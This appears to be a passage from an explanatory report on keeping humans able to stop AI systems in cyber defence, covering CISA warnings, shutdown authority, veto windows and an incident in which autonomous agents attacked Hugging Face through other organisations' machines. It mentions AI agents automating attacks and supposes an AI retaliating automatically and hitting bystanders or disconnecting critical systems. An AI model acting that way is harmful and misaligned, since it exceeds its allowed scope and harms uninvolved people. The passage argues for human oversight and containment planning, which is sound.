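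On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that it had responded to numerous attacks on federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure in which AI agents automated parts of the work. It urged organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack and to practise their response plans. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) cites the security researcher Florian Roth, who says this matters because a warning may come within seconds, but people can still need an hour to decide whether to shut down a live system. Roth recommends removing services and connections that people don't need, which gives attackers less to reach whether or not anyone has a veto.

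After the Hugging Face incident, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, published guidance based partly on an account from Hugging Face's response team. It told security chiefs to give their riskiest AI systems an independent emergency shutdown within a week, link alerts from different systems within a month, and rehearse an attack by autonomous agents within a quarter. SANS, whose former research chief co-wrote the guidance, adds that each AI agent should have a named human owner and that the authority to shut it down should exist before an incident. OpenAI is defining which kinds of model behaviour must trigger an escalation and who can decide to pause a system or cut it off.

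These measures preserve a person's power to stop an AI without requiring a veto window for every action. They also address the delays in July, when people could have intervened but either did not see the alerts or did not think they were serious.

In slides on incidents involving AI systems, Amazon Web Services (2026) describes customers whose hurried containment did more damage than the attacker, because nobody had worked out which parts of the business depended on the system they shut down. It recommends estimating beforehand how much damage each containment option would do and deciding who may accept that damage. A company that did this would have rough values for L before an attack, when there is still time to debate them.

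The case for requiring approval is much stronger when a defensive action reaches beyond the company's own network. Hugging Face could disconnect its servers without knowing who had attacked them, but it would have needed to know that to strike back, and it didn't find out for a week. The agents had worked through other organisations' accounts and machines, so an AI that retaliated automatically would probably have hit bystanders. Schneier thinks that if the agents had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that fully automated cyberattacks could make it harder for people to de-escalate. A 30-second veto would do little to prevent such a crisis, because nobody can establish who is responsible in that time.

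Hermann doesn't mention it, but his phased plan lets the department estimate p and h for actions inside the network. While people still approve every rule, the department can record what share of the AI's proposals turn out to be wrong (p) and what share of those the reviewers catch (h), though h may fall once silence lets a rule take effect. A team that starts with a veto has to guess both numbers, and it may not discover a bad guess until the AI disconnects something important.
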